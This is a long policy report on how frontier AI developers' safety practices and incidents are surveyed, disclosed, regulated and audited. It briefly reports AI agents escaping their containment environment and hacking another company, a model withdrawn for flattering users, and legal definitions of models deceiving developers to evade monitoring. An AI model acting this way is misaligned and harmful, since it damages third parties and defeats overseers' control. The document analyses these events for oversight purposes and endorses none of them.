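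Answering also gives the graders more evidence, which could matter more. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company that discloses little from one that does little. Companies that start answering provide a rough test of how much the extra evidence matters. Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering in winter 2025, and their scores rose by 0.03 and 0.32. The other five companies graded in both editions rose by 0.27 on average, although none of them had started or stopped answering.

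The 2026 results are harder to interpret. xAI dropped a full grade in both governance and information sharing, the two areas where the questionnaire supplies much of the evidence, so not answering may have lowered its grades. But Z.ai answered, and its grades in the same two areas fell nearly as much. The panel's membership also changed between editions. Companies with better practices were probably more willing to answer in 2026, and answering probably had a modest effect on their grades.

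### What the companies wrote in 2026

Five of nine companies returned the questionnaire, a respectable response rate that overstates how much they disclosed. Google DeepMind and Z.ai chose "no changes since last year" at the start of the whistleblowing section, which let them skip the rest of it, so readers have to look up their answers in the previous edition. Not all of the other three companies answered every question.

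| What the institute asked | What the companies answered |
|---|---|
| How quickly does the company promise to deal with a whistleblower's report? | One company chose an option |
| How many technical staff work on each safety team? | Z.ai wrote "10+", and nobody else gave a number |
| Which parts of the safety framework are not yet in place? | Anthropic and Meta, which had reported that most parts were, left the space empty |
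| What safety testing must come before wide use inside the company? | OpenAI chose "Other" and mostly described how it monitors its models |
| Which of five emergency measures does the company have? | Z.ai ticked all five, OpenAI described its own arrangements, Anthropic gave links, and the other two gave no answer |

Only one of the nine companies gave a new answer to the question about whistleblowers' reports. Four returned no survey, two skipped the section and two left the question blank. The question included an option for companies without any deadlines. The two blanks don't prove that those companies lacked deadlines, but the panel found that even the best companies' policies were weak on how they investigate reports.

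Anthropic often answered with links to its published documents. This may be reasonable for a company that publishes a lot, and it lets readers check the original wording, but it leaves them to decide whether the document answers the question. For example, the institute asked whether each company had held a live emergency drill in the past year. A reader who follows Anthropic's links to three sources may find no mention of a drill and still not know whether the company held one.

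OpenAI's answer about emergencies also doesn't mention a drill, but it describes an occasion when the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. That is evidence of an operating practice, since users saw the model change. Z.ai makes a stronger claim by ticking five boxes but provides nothing to support it.

Companies' comments sometimes contradicted the boxes they ticked. The institute asked whether the released model was the same version that had gone through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind ticked the option for companies that had changed the model and described every change in its documentation. But its comment said there had been very minor changes, which the summary for that model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not mention. With only tick boxes, the survey would have recorded that Google DeepMind had documented every change.

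Companies also did not always follow the survey's definitions. The institute asked whether "independent" organisations had tested the model, and defined independent as having no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI answered yes and listed several testers. In response to the next question, about each tester's ties, it named only three as having no financial ties: the American and British government AI institutes and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had also decided not to evaluate this model directly. Google DeepMind also answered yes, and wrote that it pays its testers but never makes payment depend on their conclusions. Paid testers can do honest work, but the experiment in Gujarat showed how much it matters who chooses and pays auditors.

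The institute also asked whether companies had a plan to keep the artificial general intelligence (AGI) they are trying to build safe and controllable. AGI means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Four companies answered yes, and Google DeepMind gave no answer. Yet the evidence sheets prepared for the panel record no explicit strategy for controlling AGI at Anthropic or OpenAI, and none at Meta. OpenAI and Meta had linked to documents that they evidently considered plans. Anthropic ticked that its plan was internal, but in the space for explaining why, it linked to a document on its own website. Z.ai also reported an unpublished plan, which outsiders can't assess.

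### Answers that counted against the company

Several companies publicly admitted gaps. OpenAI reported that it had no written policy requiring it to tell any outside authority if tests showed that a model exceeded OpenAI's limit for unacceptable risk. It also disclosed that external testers had finished only after the model was widely used inside the company. Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no independent tests before release and had not published a safety framework.

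Such answers are more credible than ticked boxes for good practices, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness. They also weaken the argument that firms will be candid only if a survey is anonymous. Some of these admissions revealed little, since anyone could see that Z.ai had published no framework. OpenAI's answer about internal use revealed more, because outsiders would have had trouble finding that out.

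The index gave OpenAI little reason to be so candid again. Two of its main recommendations to OpenAI were to assess the risks of internal use beforehand and to commit to notifying authorities. Anthropic and Meta left the question about notifying authorities blank, and neither received a recommendation about it. A company reading the index could conclude that leaving a question blank is safer than honestly answering "no". A government could remove that incentive by publishing each blank as prominently as a bad answer.

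### Errors after the companies replied

The institute seems to have made its own mistakes when it processed the answers. On the question about the tested and released versions, the published table gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind identical answers, both of which refer to Gemini, so OpenAI's real answer is unknown. Google DeepMind reported that its safety framework was "fully implemented", but the sheet given to the graders lists implementation as "in progress".

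The index also says that OpenAI was the only company to disclose whether external tests came before or after wide internal use, though a second company answered "before" in the published responses. These errors probably changed the grades very little, but they misdescribe named companies, so a survey body should let each company check its entry before publication.

A larger limitation, which the institute acknowledges, is that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. The institute also advocates its own position on AI. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until it has strong public support and there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Of the nine companies' leaders, only Z.ai's chief executive had signed.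 A developer that opposes such a ban may see the questionnaire as part of a campaign and decline to answer, regardless of its safety practices.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments began in 2023 under Japan's presidency, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. According to the OECD's web page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD launched a standard form in February 2025 for organisations to report how they follow the code. The OECD publishes all the reports but doesn't grade them.

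The form covers the code's 11 actions under seven themes. Three themes overlap with the Future of Life Institute's questions: identifying risks, managing them, and handling governance and incidents. The other four are transparency, marking AI-generated content, research and investment, and wider human interests. In the first version, organisations mostly answered in their own words. That lets a company explain an unusual arrangement, but it makes it hard to count how many companies follow a given practice. If one company describes an incident plan and another doesn't mention one, a reader can't tell whether the second has no plan or just didn't write about it.

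The first round produced 25 reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part, but Meta, xAI and Mistral did not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The three Chinese companies in the 2026 index did not report either. The three developers that reported had a mean score of 2.32 in that index, compared with 0.75 for the other six, so this form too drew its answers from the top of the ranking. (Taking part in it is another of the index's indicators, with the same small effect on the score.)

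The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed reports from 20 organisations and described its insights as preliminary. The organisations came from diverse sectors and countries, and a minority were frontier developers. The analysis is therefore more useful for identifying the methods organisations report than for estimating how many frontier developers use them.

Salesforce, an American business software company, was among the first to report. Goldman, its chief ethical and humane use officer, explains the framework's appeal in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), a post on the OECD's blog. Goldman values a common language for describing trustworthy AI while countries are writing different rules. Salesforce also helped develop the second version, so this is a supporter's account. The title is another reason for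 caution, because a company that hopes its report will win customers has little reason to include its failures.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD released a new version of its questionnaire in late May 2026. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026) explain in *Inside AI risk management* that several questions now combine tick boxes with written descriptions. Readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. The OECD also simplified the form for smaller firms, opened it to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, and added questions about AI agents.

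Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026. The OECD had planned to base its next analysis on reports received by 1 September, but has since extended the deadline to 15 January 2027, so the full results are not out yet. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026), published on 1 December, contains the first detailed figures.

| Practice | Organisations | Share of those with agents |
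|---|---|---|
| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 of 31 | |
| Report specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| Describe how agents fit into their risk management over a system's life | 16 | 62% |
| Describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach | 8 | 31% |

The drop from 77% to 31% resembles the gap in British finance between firms with AI policies and firms that monitor their systems. But the figures may measure different things, because an organisation counts towards the 31% only if it chose to describe such an assessment. Others may do the same work without mentioning it, so the 31% is best read as a minimum, if the descriptions are accurate. Asking organisations directly whether they do whole-system assessments, and when they last did one, would show whether the drop reflects a difference in practice or only in what they chose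 to describe.

The wider membership makes the framework more representative of organisations that work with AI, but no better as a survey of frontier developers. One of the 31 reports came from a micro-enterprise. Its careful checks on each AI tool may be a good example for other small firms, but it counts equally with a frontier developer, so the percentages show little about the companies whose models carry the most severe risks. As with the British finance surveys, the change in membership also makes the rounds hard to compare.

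Version 2.0 of the form could still make voluntary answers easier to check. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the form with the European Union's AI rules. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions concern matters those rules also cover, and that 58% of these, or about 46% of all the questions, align strongly or partially with the rules. For the questions that align, a developer operating in Europe may already have prepared evidence for the authorities, and would take a risk by telling the public something different.

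### Promises compared with public evidence

Researchers can also assess companies without sending them any questions. In 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 indicators and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had released by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

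The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, and some of the 16 mostly don't develop models. If everything the companies published is accurate, 17% is a lower bound on what they did on weight security, and the true figure could be far higher. The study provides strong evidence that the public could not tell whether companies had kept their promises, but much weaker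 evidence that companies had broken them.

A survey average leaves out companies that don't respond, whereas Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as failure, which tends to understate what companies do. Publishing both figures would show how much the result depends on the companies that don't respond.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored what 12 companies promise in their published safety frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies are expected to state how much risk they will accept and who can stop an unsafe operation.

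Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the benchmark comes from industries that have managed serious risks for decades. It may be fairer to compare each company with what its competitors already do. A company that matched the best score any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where that combined score was 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The novelty of AI can hardly explain this, since companies in other industries have long had internal auditors.

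Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Weak wording and dropped commitments make a framework easier to implement fully, so a company's claim to have done so is less informative. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented its framework. According to the institute, the company committed in the first version to pausing development or deployment in some circumstances, said in the second only that its response might involve a pause, and made no such commitment in the third.

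The scores measure only documented practice, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than it has written down. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of the scoring depended on their judgment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all updated their frameworks in April 2026, so the scores from December 2025 don't describe their current documents.

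Anthropic came first in both this study and the 2026 index, but the two results are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, although its panel assigned the grades separately. The study and the index also both relied on documents that the companies wrote about themselves, so a false statement in a framework could have distorted both results.

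## What the law makes frontier AI developers report

Companies face no penalty for leaving the Future of Life Institute's questions blank. The US government came closest to a compulsory, recurring survey of frontier developers in September 2024, when the Department of Commerce published a plan for one, but the plan never took effect. State and European laws now mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents rather than answer a common list of questions.

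### The quarterly survey that never began

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the plan in a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The Act also lets officials inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, so the Bureau could have compelled companies to answer and checked what they said.

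The rule covered any American company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, such as single additions or multiplications. It also covered any American company acquiring a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. Companies that planned to do either within six months were covered too. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training threshold in less than 12 days.

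Companies would have notified the Bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October. The Bureau would then have sent each company questions, with 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. The questions had to cover at least four topics:

- training under way or planned, and how the company protects it from attack
- who holds the model's weights, and how the company guards them
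- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company did about them
- anything else about safety, reliability or risks to national security

A company that had reported once and then had nothing more to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. These confirmations would have let the Bureau distinguish a company with no relevant activity from one that had ignored the form, which is usually impossible with a voluntary survey.

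The Bureau had already tried a version of the survey on 26 January 2024, when it sent mandatory questions to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposal, published more than seven months later, includes none of the results and estimates only that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds. The Act generally keeps such answers confidential, so officials might have learned a great deal from a quarterly survey and published almost none of it.

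The Bureau expected the survey to take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. But the Bureau would have depended on companies' accounts of their own tests unless it used its inspection powers. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) argued in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* that the quarterly questions should be broader, to give a more valid picture of red-teaming and safety practices. The institute also wanted a confidential channel for workers, who could have been a second source on their company.

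The proposal was still not final in November 2024, according to AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and the quarterly reports never began.

### The duties now in law

California acted first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill as drafted would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

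Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds yearly audits by an independent third party. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audits start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

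The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets duties for developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how they can meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

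| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
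| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus redacted audit reports | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed |
| What they file | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports and a registration | Incident reports and audit reports | The framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
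| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A separate maximum for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who sees the filings | The state emergency office, which may pass incident reports to other authorities | A new office in the state's financial regulator | For audit reports, the state emergency agency and attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |

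*New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, covers the New York deadline and registration, and Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act* covers the fines. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) gives the Illinois deadline, and Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) explains who receives the audits.

Of the three state laws, only California's has been in force long enough to produce any filings. Developers and members of the public submit reports through an online portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The portal's page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not include a count of reports. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly anonymised and combined summary of the incident reports it has reviewed. With so few companies, it will be hard to keep their identities hidden.

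Until then, outsiders can see very little. Critics complained that the law's transparency measures stop short of full public visibility (CalMatters, 2025). Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. This confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report, but it also means nobody outside government can check whether a well-publicised failure led to a report.

### Whether an event counts as an incident

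SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is someone accessing, altering or stealing a model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

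A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The imaginary cases below show how high these thresholds are.

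| Event | Would the developer have to report it in California? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Theft counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| AI agents break into another company's computers and do $20 million of damage | Probably not | The damage is far below $1 billion |
| A user kills 30 people with a chemical weapon that a model helped to design | Probably not, if few others are seriously hurt | The threshold is more than 50 people |
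| A model escapes its developer's control and one person is injured | Yes | Any bodily injury is enough after a loss of control |
| A model hides its actions from monitoring during ordinary work | It depends | The developer has to judge whether this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe |

Something like the second case has already happened. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A yearly count of incidents that meet this threshold could therefore be zero in a year when AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

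State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of that bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

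The European code covers more incidents than California's law. Its signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code lists theft of model weights as an example of a serious breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer whose weights were stolen could therefore have to tell the European authorities but not California. If the two governments later published their incident totals, the difference could reflect their definitions more than safety.

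Even under a broad definition, the company is the first to decide whether an event counts as an incident. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. If its staff notice strange behaviour but classify it as an ordinary fault, the company has no incident to report, as happened with much of the harm in the hospital studies. The law also doesn't require a developer with no incidents to say so. The absence of a report could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that the legal department decided the event didn't count.

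The company still makes that decision under the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York's definition includes the same clauses on loss of control and deception as California's.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. If a developer had a one in five chance of being caught hiding an incident, California's maximum fine for one violation would cost it $200,000 on average, which is little for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. The bad publicity would probably cost it more. Under the European maximum, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could owe $300 million, or $60 million on average with the same chance of detection. Both averages are rough guides to the incentive, because prosecutors might count several violations in one case and regulators seldom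 impose the maximum.

### What the published documents reveal

SB 53 does more to make safety frameworks credible than to reveal incidents. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model is too dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from its internal use of models. A company that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can be fined.

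These rules turn a documented practice into a promise that the state's attorney general can enforce, but the company decides what to promise. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. One developer could therefore promise to halt training at a fixed level of danger, another could promise to consider its options, and both would comply fully. Fines for breaking a framework may encourage the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks.

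A company can also legally weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can at least compare the two versions, whereas under a purely voluntary system they might have had to discover the change themselves.

The report on each new model must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A reader can learn that an outside group tested the model, but not necessarily how long the group had, what access it got, or whether it agreed with the developer's conclusion. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

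Developers send summaries of risks from internal use only to the state. Outsiders would have great trouble finding out about this use any other way, so these filings could be among the most valuable the law produces. They are due every three months by default, but a developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the state in writing. The duty covers summaries of "any assessment" the company makes, so officials get no summary of a risk the company didn't think to assess.

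Employees are the main check on these reports. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, but only if their job is to manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. Other staff still have the protection of general whistleblower law. MORSECORP's head of security brought the lawsuit over its false security score, and a regulator can't count on such a person coming forward each time.

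The state laws also leave out social harms, a common kind of harm that includes addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues sort risks into four categories and find that California and New York fully cover information security, partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover social harms. They rate the European code as covering the first three fully and social harms partly. The American frontier laws therefore largely exclude chatbot conversations about suicide, which may involve far more people than any other documented harm from these models.

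### Washington's voluntary arrangements

The US federal government has no law equivalent to SB 53, but it reached several voluntary arrangements with developers in 2026. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, casts doubt on whether the framework is voluntary in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of one of its own models at the government's request.

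Access before release lets government testers see what a model can do without relying on the company's description, but it doesn't show them whether the company follows its own safety procedures. The public learns even less, and The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, officials would not disclose details of the arrangement.

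Companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House set dates, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). SpaceX owns xAI, which did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire in 2026, so the accord could bring in information that a voluntary survey missed.

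The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must have hired their auditors. An auditor hired in December can start learning how the company works, but can't check it against standards that don't exist yet. Companies may also hire auditors for very different tasks. One auditor might spend three weeks testing a chatbot while another spends a year examining how a company decides to release models, and both companies could report that they have an outside auditor.

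### What an audit could detect

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make such differences clear. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company says and can be more confident in the conclusion. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI models for developers, so some of them could benefit from more audits. They still openly describe what the cheaper audits would miss.

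| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
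| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs, decision records and past incidents, and interviews across the company | Negligence, selective use of good test results, and failures to follow policy | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and relevant communications, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
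| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of all computing, and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered the first level achievable immediately and expected the second to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

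Illinois's audits will add much more to existing disclosures if they reach the second level, where auditors can check whether a developer uses its controls in practice. At the first level, auditors still take most of the company's statements on trust. If a developer's framework says that a safety committee must approve each release, a first-level auditor can confirm that the rule exists, much as a survey would. A second-level auditor can read the committee's records, interview its members and check whether it approved a particular model before release.

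An accurate audit can still mislead readers about the company as a whole. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's public chatbot refuses dangerous requests. The developer may also run an internal research model that the auditor never saw, with fewer restrictions and more access to the company's computers. Or it may keep its public service secure but leave its model weights on a poorly protected server. Brundage and colleagues call these "abstraction errors" and argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making.

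Because developers constantly change their systems, a conclusion about a model can become out of date within days or weeks. Yearly audits suit matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release. For those that change quickly, Brundage and colleagues recommend automatic monitoring, and certificates that lapse when a company makes a major change. Without such limits, a company could keep displaying an old audit alongside a model it has since altered.

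### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Illinois will require each developer to hire its own auditor, and each company also hires one under the federal accord. This creates the same conflict of interest that distorted the old pollution audits in Gujarat. AI auditors also depend on developers for access to future models, so they may soften their conclusions even if they don't need the fee.

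Making payment independent of the result is necessary, but auditors may still hope to be hired again. Rules in other industries treat an auditor's independence as at risk when more than about 10% or 15% of its fees come from one client. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to stay within the 10% limit, and ten developers is roughly the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could earn some of their income elsewhere.

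The paper also describes funding models in which developers don't pay their auditors directly. Insurers could pay, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could run a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. If ten developers each needed a $1 million second-level audit, the fund would need about $10 million a year. The paper doesn't choose between these models because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it urges progress before the sector grows much further.

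Auditors with no ties to developers will be hard to find under any payment model. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety. Some people who work on AI policy also move to developers or to government. By the time the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (2026), its report on implementing SB 53, one author had moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. Banning people with ties to developers from audits would remove much of the available expertise, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent company employees work on narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit.

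### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers have good reason to worry about who sees their records. Details of how a company trains a model are valuable to competitors, and the results of dangerous-capability tests could help an attacker. The Commerce Department itself called the answers it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing them. Several developers may also use the same auditor, which creates a risk that one company's methods will reach another.

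Other industries manage similar risks. When one company considers buying a competitor, a separate "clean team" may examine the competitor's confidential records without passing them to the buyer's managers. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises, use its computers, and face penalties for leaks. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have tried technology that lets an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their information secret, but only on small systems not in commercial use. So for the most valuable models, the developer would still have to trust the auditor to some extent.

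Outside reviewers can check safety documents that the public sees only in redacted form. METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. This kind of review protects sensitive text much better than publishing it would, and gives readers more reason to trust the published version. It happens only if the company agrees or the law requires it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

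The security objection also applies to government, because a central collection of companies' weaknesses would attract spies. To reduce this risk, SB 53 limits access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. But according to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have already had research-related secrets stolen, so records kept inside the companies aren't necessarily safe either.

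Companies also complain about the cost of complying with several laws at once. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state rules, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the same three laws largely harmonised and, in practice, a national standard. Judging by the laws' texts, a developer can mostly write its frameworks and model reports once, but incident deadlines differ and only Illinois requires an outside audit. California and New York can both accept compliance with a suitable federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes for New York. If Congress or a federal agency wrote such a rule, it would reduce duplication.

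For the largest companies, cost is a weak argument against audits. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue at a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share at its biggest competitors. Staff time would add to that. The argument is stronger for small companies, which might give up on a product if they had to pay for an audit first. The state laws exempt them from the most expensive duties. In California, a small company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

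Industry's objections have already shaped what the public can learn. SB 53 was weakened after lobbying by technology companies, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. A draft that the California State Assembly analysed in July 2025 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final law requires none. Not every change weakened the bill, since the final law lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

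## Designing a recurring programme for AI safety practices and incidents

A government planning a yearly survey of AI safety can learn from the earlier cases, where the main error depended on who asked the questions and how.

| Who asked, and about what | Did firms have to answer? | Did anyone check the answers? | Largest known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| British financial regulators, AI | No | No | Firms that did not reply |
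| US Census Bureau, AI | No | No | A narrow wording |
| Researchers and the World Bank, bribery | No | Only by statistical methods | False denials |
| EPA, toxic releases | Yes | Researchers used air monitors | Inaccurate estimates, some probably too low |
| Gujarat's regulator, pollution | Yes | Engineers repeated the readings | False readings from auditors whom the plants paid |
| BLS, workplace injuries | Yes | Researchers used compensation claims | Injuries missing from employers' logs |
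| US hospitals, harm to patients | Hospitals expected staff to report | Physicians read medical records | Harm that staff did not see as reportable |
| US defence department, computer security | Yes, to win contracts | Rarely | Scores that were too high, by an unknown amount |
| Australia's financial regulator, AI governance | In effect, since it licenses the firms | It read documents and met some firms | One answer covering very different practices |
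| Future of Life Institute, AI safety | No | Only against public documents | Silent companies and blank answers |
| California, serious AI incidents | Yes | Outsiders can't tell | A definition that leaves out serious incidents |

More firms replied when they were required to, but factories still filed poor estimates and employers still left out injuries. Whenever someone compared the answers with an outside source, they found large errors. These cases probably make surveys look less reliable than they usually are, because researchers tend to check figures they already distrust. But AI controls resemble the worst cases in that outsiders can rarely see them and an honest answer may get the firm into trouble.

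The many firms that use AI and the ten or so frontier developers need separate programmes. The examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source.

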